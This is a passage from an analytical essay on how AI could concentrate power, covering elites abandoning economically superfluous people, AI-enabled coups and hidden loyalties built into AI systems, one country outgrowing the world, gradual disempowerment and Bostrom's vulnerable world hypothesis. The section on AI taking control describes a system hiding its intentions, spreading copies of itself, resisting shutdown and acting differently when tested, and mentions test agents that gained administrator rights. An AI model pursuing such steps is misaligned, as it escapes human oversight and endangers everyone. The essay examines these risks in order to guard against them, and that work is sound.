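Frase doesn't present exterminism as a forecast. In the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, he calls his four futures simplified "ideal types", and Szetela reports that he expects some mixture of them. A discussion of the book on e-flux, an art and theory platform, says exterminism is in a sense already here, because post-industrial societies have mistreated people they regard as economically superfluous. This is true of neglect, which requires much less than killing does. An elite that controls the resources and has no use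 for other people can spend nothing on them without fearing them or having given up on walls and welfare payments.

### Killing without helpers

YonatanK, a pseudonymous software developer, argues that ordinary rivalry could be motive enough. YonatanK's introduction to *Populectomy* (2025), a longer essay, summarises the argument roughly like this:

1. Until now, anyone who wanted to kill a large number of people has needed many willing helpers.
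2. The helpers don't want to be killed themselves, so cooperating with rivals has been better than eliminating them.
3. AI will make the helpers unnecessary.
4. Therefore large-scale cooperation will end, and mass civilisation with it.

One reader took this to mean that AI would have an incentive to keep the human population low. YonatanK replied that the incentives belong to humans, and their AI does what they tell it. YonatanK had argued earlier that groups nobody now considers dangerous would gain the means and the motive to reduce the population, perhaps with AI well short of human level. Once the population was as small as they wanted, competition would end, and they could stop developing AI because it would no longer be worth the risk. YonatanK also believes that a very small population with a few carefully chosen technologies would be a better future, preferably reached without violence,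 but concludes that people should resist AI.

The first two premises are truer of majorities than of minorities. Organisers of mass killings have often found many helpers by targeting a group the helpers didn't belong to, as in Rwanda in 1994. The need for helpers has made it hard to kill most of a society, but automation could remove that obstacle.

But the conclusion holds only if people cooperate mainly because killing one another would leave them worse off. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, which take far fewer willing people to use than an army does. Some Americans urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Their government didn't start one, and it spent heavily on rebuilding Germany and Japan, which it had just defeated. This is only partial evidence against the assumption, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could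 have overrun much of Europe in response. Still, the American government also wanted foreigners as trading partners and allies, and many Americans would have found a war of extermination abhorrent.

YonatanK later offered money for serious replies in *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025). The longest came from the commenter Mitchell Porter, who thinks leaders of great powers can contemplate terrible acts but generally don't want to exterminate humanity. If one power gained an overwhelming advantage, he would expect it to disarm its rivals, perhaps by permanently taking away their advanced technology and leaving them to live as peasants. He says no country has ever had such an advantage for long, and he thinks AI-assisted war or genocide is more likely than the killing of nearly everyone.

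Disarming people would give the winner most of the security that killing them would, though the winner would have to enforce it indefinitely. Porter's example is Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*, in which a group of scientists and managers uses a new technology to seize power. Most of humanity then dies, possibly with the group's involvement, and the group keeps a monopoly on advanced technology to stop humanity from destroying itself. YonatanK replied that novelists need oppressed heroes, but a rational ruling group wouldn't keep an oppressed population that might rebel. This reply repeats Frase's fifth premise and has the same weakness.

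Another commenter, Seth Herd, expects that someone who used AI to kill most of humanity would probably soon rebuild civilisation according to their own vision. Such a person would want certain people gone but would have no objection to a large population. Herd therefore calls the outcome a catastrophe, but a comparatively mild one for humanity's long-term future. YonatanK objects that most people care a great deal about whether they and everyone they know are killed, whatever happens to the species.

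Another problem with the argument is that coalition members might turn on one another. If a thousand people can kill everyone else without helpers, then a hundred of them may be able to kill the other nine hundred, and ten the other ninety. YonatanK says that competition ends when the population reaches its target, but doesn't explain in these posts why the members would stop there. Perhaps each could retaliate against the others, but then retaliation might also have protected people outside the coalition. Friends and relatives may trust one another enough to stop. People without that trust would have good reason not to join, like the defectors in selectorate theory who fear that a new ruler will discard them.

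Moral restraint protects people less if one group can act alone. Suppose ten groups have the necessary AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of being willing to use it this way. The chance that at least one is willing is 40%. A commenter called Mars_Will_Be_Ours suspects that people without empathy are more likely to rise to the top, but thinks that elites mostly compete, so some major country would object or follow a different strategy. Competition helps if the others can stop the first group to act, but otherwise more competitors only make it more likely that one of them will be willing.

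### States that stop supporting their people

In *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a forum post from 2026, nobody has to fear or hate the victims. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which the argument doesn't require.) Put more briefly than in the post, the steps are:

1. A state's power comes from military strength and trade, which have always needed human labour.
2. AI will do most of that labour.
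3. Most of the economy currently produces things for people, such as food, housing and healthcare.
4. A state can redirect these resources to weapons, industry and exports.
5. A state many times stronger than its rivals can overrun them.
6. Therefore every state must stop supporting its population, or a state that has done so will overrun it.

The post argues that a government that killed its own people used to lose power because it lost workers, but that after automation, doing so would increase its power many times over. Rivals would have to decide to stop it based on a forecast, and the government would probably have nuclear weapons, so the post concludes that they would copy it instead.

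Whether the multiple is "large" depends on how rich the economy is. Suppose a state has the world's average income, and that it again costs $10,000 a year to support one person. Today, a state that supported nobody would have about three times as much left over as one that supported everybody. In an economy ten times richer, it would have only 7% more. The lead is also limited if both states reinvest everything they don't spend on people, at the same rate of return. If output starts at Y and the cost of supporting people stays fixed at C, the economy of the state that supports nobody never becomes more than Y/(Y − C) times as large as the other's. That limit is about 3.2 for today's economy and 1.07 for the richer one.

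If people's living standards rise in step with output, however, a state that spends nothing on people keeps extending its lead. With a 30% yearly return and a tenth of output always going to people, it is twice as large as a state that supports them after 30 years. A government could avoid falling behind like this by letting support rise more slowly than the economy, which would still leave people much better off than they are now. The danger is greater early on, when machines have replaced workers but haven't yet made the world rich. A government preparing for war within five years would count only what it could use by then, so the tiny gain that a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected from killing humanity doesn't apply here. That estimate assumes an AI expanding into space.

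One commenter replied to the doom argument that inertia alone makes it unlikely that states would actively kill their own populations. The commenter agreed, though, that any spending on human welfare could end up taking away from what states can spend on autonomous weapons and supercomputers. The author answered that people would mostly be displaced and starve as food, water and land went to other uses, and that governments might turn to killing if people resisted.

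That claim is weaker and has more historical support. In 1932 and 1933 the Soviet government exported large amounts of grain, partly to pay for industrial machinery, while millions of its citizens starved. It did this even though it needed peasants to grow the grain. Inertia would also protect people somewhat against neglect, because governments find it hard to withdraw pensions and food subsidies while voters or rioters can still punish them. But if wages disappear and no government programme replaces them, people become destitute without any official deciding that they should.

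Another reply is that even if drones are better than guns, a great power with fewer drones can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The author responded that the first states to reach this stage will already have nuclear weapons. Those weapons make it harder to stop the first state that abandons its people, but they also make it harder for that state to overrun others that have them, so step 6 no longer follows for nuclear powers. Nine states, with slightly less than half of the world's population, have nuclear weapons. The rest would have to rely on allies or, as the commenter fears, build their own. Deterrence would also fail if a state's lead in AI let it disable its rivals' weapons before they could use them.

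It is also unclear what the leaders would be competing for. Most leaders want power partly to protect their nation, and they can't do that by destroying it. They and their officials also have relatives and friends among the people they would be abandoning. If leaders on all sides feel this way, they have a strong interest in an agreement, and violations would be unusually easy to detect because a government couldn't hide the disappearance of fifty million people. This attachment offers less protection to minorities, foreigners and anyone else the leaders don't regard as their own.

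### Rulers who wanted more people

There is good historical evidence that rulers have wanted people for their labour. In October 1966, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most Romanian women under 45 with fewer than four children. The government wanted a larger population and workforce. Births rose from about 274,000 in 1966 to about 528,000 in 1967, then fell as women found illegal ways to end pregnancies. By 1983 the birth rate was back to roughly its level before the decree. Thousands of women died from unsafe abortions. Yet the same government let more than 200,000 ethnic Germans leave in return for payments from West Germany.

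The economist Evsey Domar gave a more general explanation in his 1970 article *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. He argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If land is plentiful and peasants can move, they will farm for themselves rather than work for a landlord. A government that wants to support a class of landowners therefore has to stop the peasants from moving. Russia did so in stages between the late sixteenth century and 1649, while peasants were leaving for newly conquered land. Domar recognised that scarce labour isn't enough to produce serfdom, because serfdom declined in England after the Black Death, when workers were scarce.

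Both cases support the premise that rulers valued people for their work, but neither is evidence that being useful made people safe or free. Ceaușescu forced women to bear children, and the tsars turned peasants into something close to property. If machines take over the work, rulers lose one reason to oppress people as well as one reason to keep them alive.

The Scottish Highlands show what can happen when people's labour loses its value. Around 1800, many landlords there needed tenants to gather and burn seaweed, which yielded alkali for making soap and glass, and they supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of the alkali collapsed, landlords increasingly evicted tenants, let the land for sheep because that paid better, and sometimes paid for the tenants' passage to Canada. The landlords didn't want the tenants dead, but they could send them somewhere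 else, which an authority that ruled the whole Earth could not do.

Gulf monarchies protect their wealth by limiting who may claim a share of it. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates is a citizen, and foreigners can rarely become citizens. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. Governments have an incentive to restrict citizenship because $30 billion a year would provide $100,000 for each of 300,000 citizens, but only $10,000 for each of 3 million residents.

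These governments still admit millions of foreigners because they need workers. A foreigner who loses his job usually loses the right to stay, while citizens get the most generous treatment even though their labour matters less to the economy. This supports the idea that rulers will exclude people to avoid sharing with them. But it also counts against concluding directly that rulers don't want people they don't need, since the citizens' position rests on law, kinship and political support.

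### When governments commit mass killing

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to "politicide", the mass killing of political opponents. She found six factors that, measured a year earlier, distinguished these 35 from the rest with 74% accuracy: the scale of political upheaval, earlier genocides, an elite ideology that excludes some group, autocracy, an elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and low foreign trade. Always predicting no mass killing would be almost as accurate, at 72%, but would miss all 35 cases.

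None of the six factors measures whether the government needed the victims' labour. The closest is foreign trade, since a government that depends on foreign customers may have more to lose. Fear seems to explain the record better than the need for labour does. Harff lists 37 episodes up to 2001, some of which she merges for the statistical analysis, and classifies 32 of them as at least partly politicides. In those cases, the perpetrators chose victims largely for opposing the regime or belonging to a group that did.

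In *Draining the Sea*, a study of 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) similarly find that mass killing is often a calculated strategy of regimes fighting major guerrilla insurgencies. Guerrillas rely on civilians for supplies, so governments that can't defeat the guerrillas in combat attack the civilians who help them or might do so. Automation could weaken this motive by helping governments find the fighters themselves, which would leave them less to gain from attacking everyone nearby.

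*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) provides the best evidence for the arguments about unneeded people. Its model predicts that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, society is polarised, institutions limit how unequally groups can share that income, and labour is unproductive. Data by country and by ethnic group support the role of oil, gas and diamonds, and of the other main factors.

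A simplified example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose two groups of five million people must share $10 billion a year of oil income in proportion to their numbers, so the ruling group gets $5 billion. If the other group were half as large, the ruling group would get two-thirds, or about $6.7 billion, but it would lose whatever the missing 2.5 million people had contributed to it through their work. It would gain overall if each of those people had contributed less than about $670 a year. Advanced AI could create the same conditions by generating large incomes that don't depend on workers and leaving workers with little to contribute.

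But the motive to kill disappears if the ruling group can keep all the oil income anyway, because it can simply exclude the others, much as Gulf governments exclude foreigners. Guaranteeing every person an equal share of the income from AI gives the ruling group a reason to want fewer claimants, so the guarantee has to come with protection against violence.

An earlier version of *Strategic Mass Killings* says massacres are usually carefully planned and independent of military goals, which seems to conflict with the findings of Valentino and colleagues, though both could be right about different cases. The earlier version also predicts more killing where the state is weak, and a state with an automated army and police would not be weak.

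Colonial settlement is probably the closest precedent for a powerful group that wants the resources people live on more than it wants their labour. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study based on 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, raises the possibility that settlers' competition for land and labour can become "eliminationist". In California, the Native population fell from about 150,000 in the mid-1840s to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, through disease, hunger and killing. Settlers used forced Native labour, but they wanted the land and gold more. They also didn't regard the victims as their own people, so the case is a better guide to conquest than to how a government would treat its own majority.

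No government on Harff's list killed most of its population. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia probably came closest, with 1.9 to 3.5 million victims in a country of roughly eight million. Their economy depended on people digging canals and growing rice by hand, so they destroyed a large part of a workforce they badly needed.

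## How one group, state or AI could gain control

Before a ruling group could abandon or kill most people, it would need enough power that nobody could stop it. It could seize a state from within, or build an economy larger than everyone else's combined. AI systems could take control from their developers. People could also lose control gradually, without anybody seizing it.

### Seizing a state from within

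A coup has always needed some soldiers to take part and many others to stay out of it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a few people, or even one, stage a coup without willing soldiers. The paper's scenarios involve AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which its authors considered far beyond the systems of the time.

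A leader whose AI systems obey him instead of the law could use them to seize power as well as to keep it. This can happen even if nobody planned it from the start. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey him.

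It is hard to specify which orders military robots should obey. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, someone has to decide in advance whose judgment the robots should follow, and robots that refused every doubtful order might be useless in a war. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that extreme actions should require several independent authorisations. A powerful leader might remove these safeguards, but would have to do so while other people could still object.

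An elected leader might not need an army to take control. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson's best example of an elected leader dismantling the checks on his power is Venezuela. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and had a new constitution within about a year. In 2004, his allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats. If AI systems did the work of officials, a leader could take similar steps with fewer people resigning, leaking or stalling.

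AI systems could be built with a hidden loyalty to one person, most likely an executive of the company that built them. To gain control this way, the executive would have to insert the loyalty unnoticed, it would have to survive inspection, and governments or armies would have to use the systems widely. In 2025, Forethought thought that inserting the loyalty would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. If AI takes over AI research, those colleagues would no longer be there to notice. One generation of systems could then pass the hidden loyalty on to the next, so an army that inspected only the finished product might be years too late.

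Outside auditors could catch this if they had full access and tools about as good as the company's own. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of selling disloyal systems, an army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being entirely disloyal. With three equal suppliers, the chance that most of the army is disloyal falls to 2.8%, but the chance that at least a third is disloyal rises to 27%. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because they could keep the other forces from intervening. Splitting the army among suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones.

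Audits also have a drawback. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might secretly keep the ability to deactivate its systems in case a government used them to seize power. An audit that found hidden loyalties would remove this check as well.

**Exclusive access to the best AI.** A few people could also have far better AI than everyone else, without the government or the army using it. They could use it for political strategy, propaganda, hacking others' military systems or developing weapons. This requires one developer to have a large lead over the others and very few people to control that developer. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of serious competitors and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company might remove most employees'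 access to its most dangerous systems for security reasons, while the chief executive kept access.

The remedy is to give the legislature, outside auditors and other independent bodies access to comparable systems before a coup begins, since a plotter with a big lead might act within weeks.

Even a successful coup would leave most of the world outside the plotters' control. 80,000 Hours says this is true of any kind of power grab, because no existing institution makes all the important decisions. But if the plotters seized the state that led the world in AI, they might be able to outgrow other states.

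### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative and tentative, suggests that a country could gain overwhelming power just by becoming much richer than everyone else. It wouldn't have to attack anybody or break international norms.

The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose AI made its economy grow by 30% a year. If the other economies together grow by a rate g, the ratio of American output to theirs after t years is

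(25/75) × (1.30/(1 + g))^t

The United States passes 90% of world output when this ratio reaches nine. If the others grow by 3%, that takes about 14 years.

| Yearly growth elsewhere | Leader passes 50% | Leader passes 90% | Leader passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 20 years | 34 years |
| 20% | 14 years | 41 years | 71 years |
| 25% | 28 years | 84 years | 145 years |

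The 30% growth rate is only an illustration, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. But the gap between the two growth rates matters more than either rate, because nobody's share would change if everyone grew by 30%.

The leader could keep growing faster because, according to Forethought, AGI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. A bigger economy may then grow faster because it is bigger. Forethought's post uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant, so an economy's growth rate is k times its current size. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of world output and starts out growing by 3% a year, while another produces 40% and starts at 2%. The larger bloc's share reaches 90% after about 31 years and 99% less than two years later. The formula can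 hold only for a while, since it implies that the larger bloc's output becomes infinite after about 33 years.

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the countries producing the other 75% of world output would outgrow an isolated United States if they traded together. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to other output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

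No country is self-sufficient. For example, firms in many countries perform different steps in making advanced chips. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with 60% of world output would still have 60%. If its economy then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. But a country that depended on one irreplaceable import could lose much more than the countries it had cut off.

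Forethought considers copying by other countries the most serious obstacle. In the table, if other countries adopt enough of the leader's technology to grow by 20% instead of 3%, the leader takes 41 years instead of 14 to pass 90%, and one of them may well overtake it in the meantime. The leader's own companies would also have strong reasons to share. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by selling advice to a German manufacturer, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To keep its lead, the American government would have to forbid such sales, which would hurt its own economy.

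A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI had replaced the staff who know the secrets. That could protect research inside a laboratory, but a foreign customer could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to block copying. A small group that had seized the country might make that effort, and so might a democratic alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states. An alliance would risk splitting, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

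The post also discusses whether one company could gain control. Suppose a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the firm's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, as the author had estimated for the period just after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. The author calls the company's success plausible but unlikely, although according to a later note, faster doubling now seems more likely than when the post was first published. A government would have nine months to notice that a private firm was acquiring more industrial capacity than any country, and would have strong reason to stop it.

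Wealth alone doesn't give a country control over others. In the late 1940s the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, but the Soviet Union still did much as it liked in eastern Europe. A country with 99% of world output would have a far larger advantage, but it would still have to turn its wealth into effective weapons or offers that others would accept.

### AI systems taking control from their developers

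To take control for itself, an AI with a reason to want power would also have to hide its intentions, or at least get through testing with them intact, obtain resources that its developers don't control, and withstand their attempts to switch it off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a superintelligence could do all of this, for example by spreading copies of itself, persuading people to leave it running, or gaining leverage from stolen information. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could offer a weak foreign government help in dominating the world. If the government accepted, believing it was using the AI, the AI would begin with human allies.

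There is some evidence for the early steps. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. But they were pursuing test scores, and their actions don't show that such systems could keep power against a determined government.

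An AI that had escaped its developers would still need electricity, replacement chips and repairs. As long as people did that work, the AI would have to persuade or threaten them, like a dictator whose soldiers might refuse orders. It would need people less as automation spread, so an attempt to take control would be more likely to succeed later. But the AI might not be able to wait. Rendall and colleagues describe a trap in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

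A human coup could also help an AI gain control. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems' goals differed from the plotters', they could keep the power for themselves. 80,000 Hours mentions that this risk could discourage coups, because plotters who fear that their AI will turn on them may not try. But it wouldn't deter plotters who don't have that fear, and they are the most likely to go ahead.

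Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what AI systems have access to, monitoring them, and shutting down any system that behaves suspiciously while they still can. Experts disagree about whether this would be enough for a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that people who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world and people who expect AI to destroy or permanently disempower humanity largely agree about how fast AI will improve. Their main disagreement is about whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

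### Losing control without a seizure

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control even if no AI and no person ever tried to take it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI will gradually become a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles.
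3. Firms and states that don't use the substitutes will lose to those that do.
4. As institutions need people less, they will respond to them less.
5. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the state.
6. Therefore people could end up with almost no influence and no way of getting it back.

Step 4 is the easiest to doubt, because people who lose their economic value might keep their political power, as pensioners do. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments still spend large sums on them, partly because they vote.

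In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar answers that elections could survive but stop mattering much. She imagines an America in which small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but rely on big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the biggest handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. Pensioners' votes are worth something because rival parties want them and the winner governs, but neither condition really holds in Hadshar's story.

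Elections might also be too slow. Rendall and colleagues quote MacAskill and Moorhouse's view that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody agrees to slow down. A president elected for four years would then govern through about forty years' worth of technological progress before voters could replace them.

This could still go wrong for the oligarchs, because people might stop trusting the AI systems if they were obviously biased. Hadshar accepts this, but worries more about a bias mild enough that people would not agree to stop using them. She also thinks the public matters less here than narrower groups such as journalists and judges, who will probably need AI to keep up with the volume of information. She would like several branches of government to have the best AI, and favours tools that help people understand what is happening. Many people still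 each have a little leverage through their work and votes, and AI could help them use it together.

Hadshar's story ends with a small group in charge, while the process Kulveit and colleagues describe might leave no human in charge. Companies and states run largely by AI might keep competing with one another, with none able to stop competing or to rule the rest. Humans would then have lost control without a singleton taking over, so there would be no usurper to overthrow.

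### Published probabilities

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Such a coup might not spread beyond one country. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

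*AGI catastrophe and takeover*, an EA Forum post, uses reference classes (groups of similar past cases) to estimate a probability of between 5% and 60% that AGI will control the resources humans now control, with a mean of roughly 16 to 26%. The author interprets this as an estimate of how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, which covers much more than a hostile takeover.

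Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such surveys don't settle whether an AI would gain control, because an AI can seek power and fail to get it.

None of these is an estimate of the probability that a single authority will rule the world. To get one from Davidson's 10%, we would need to know how likely it is that the coup would happen in a country that leads in AI, and that the plotters would then dominate everyone else. If we assume 50% for each, purely for illustration, the result is 2.5%. 80,000 Hours gives no number for extreme concentration of power, saying only that it is likely enough to be very concerning, which may be the most anyone can defend at the moment.

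### Why power might stay divided

Power is still quite widely distributed. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Several companies also compete at the frontier of AI. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific questions. A government that distrusts one of them can buy from another, and each company has an interest in exposing its rivals' misconduct.

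A lead in AI is also hard to keep. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have usually trailed the best closed models by months rather than years. How much a three-month lag matters depends on the speed of progress. If the capabilities that matter for seizing power double every four months, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as its followers. If AI research by AI shortened the doubling time to two weeks, the same lag would make the leader about 90 times as capable. Open models therefore protect well against a slow rise to power but poorly against a sudden one. People who download a model also need chips to run it, and someone who can run a hundred copies can't match a company that can run a hundred million.

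80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback from AI improving AI may be weak, in which case no developer would get far ahead. Spies could also shorten a developer's lead. I am wary of relying on any one of these obstacles, but a would-be ruler has to overcome all of them at about the same time.

Nuclear weapons make it dangerous to conquer a rival even with a large lead. If a defence stopped 99% of 500 incoming warheads, five would still arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, nevertheless expects superintelligence to give an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Some hope and others fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile shield that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would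 struggle to overcome them.

A state that accepted Aschenbrenner's argument might attack before its deterrent stopped working. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, were visibly under way. Deterrence may therefore preserve the balance of power for a time but make its end more violent. It also does nothing against a coup at home or a gradual loss of control, because a government cannot credibly threaten to bomb its own capital to stop either.

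The most general reason to expect a balance of power is that almost everyone would lose from its collapse, including most of those who are powerful now. Generals, billionaires, party leaders and the heads of rival companies would all be subject to a new ruler. Forethought argues that they should support safeguards while none of them knows who would gain control. Hadshar has heard the objection that people will see the danger and become sensible, but she isn't counting on it because it doesn't seem to have happened before.

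A shared interest in not being displaced can also lead people to seize power. A general who thinks a rival will soon take over can protect himself by helping to stop the rival or by seizing power first, and 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to the danger could set off a scramble for power. His choice probably depends on whether he can see what the rival is doing. If audits and disclosure let him check, he can more safely wait.

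## The case for a central authority as protection against catastrophe

Dividing power prevents anyone from ruling everyone, but it also means that nobody can reliably stop a state, a company or a lone fanatic from causing a disaster. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument that this inability could be fatal. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that have mixed effects or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than good policy.

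Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have spent their time guessing the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows, people abandon the cities, and the police raid homes and execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

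### The hypothesis and its four types of danger

The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features:

1. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes.
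2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

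He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, as in the example of the glass and metal (Type 1).
- It gives powerful actors a reason to cause mass destruction. The Cold War would have been more dangerous if whichever side struck first could have destroyed all the other's missiles and submarines (Type 2a).
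- It gives a great many people a reason to do a little harm, which adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the real one (Type 2b).
- It destroys civilisation by accident, although everyone involved is careful (Type 0). In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. Before the first atomic test, other scientists had calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

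### Why Bostrom ends up with policing and world governance

Stopping all technological progress would prevent anyone from inventing a technology that destroys civilisation by default, but Bostrom considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which gains time but doesn't help against a danger that has no defence.

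Changing people's motives looks even less promising for Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a new technology. The number might be anywhere from one to ten thousand. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers saves civilisation only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

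That leaves two remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act regardless of the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. Even if the police stopped 99.99%, there would be a 55% chance of at least one success, and a single attack with an engineered pathogen might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

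He illustrates this level of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. At $140 per person a year, watching 8 billion people would cost $1.1 trillion, or just under 1% of world output. This is far cheaper than giving each person a human-level AI as a guard, because the software only has to detect a few kinds of behaviour.

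The second remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using a black ball and to make them police their own citizens. Bostrom argues that a state that refused to police its citizens because it valued privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, except that it would endanger everyone. The hypothesis doesn't require the governing institution to be democratic. One superpower that could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency would be enough.

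Bostrom asks only for the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. A capacity this narrow is much easier to describe than to build, because a camera that can record somebody culturing a pathogen can also record who attends a political meeting.

Waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond. A surveillance system would take years to build and international agreements can take decades, but somebody could post instructions for a weapon online tomorrow. Even when everyone knew during the Cold War that nuclear war was possible, governments kept most of the weapons. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

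### Russell's world government

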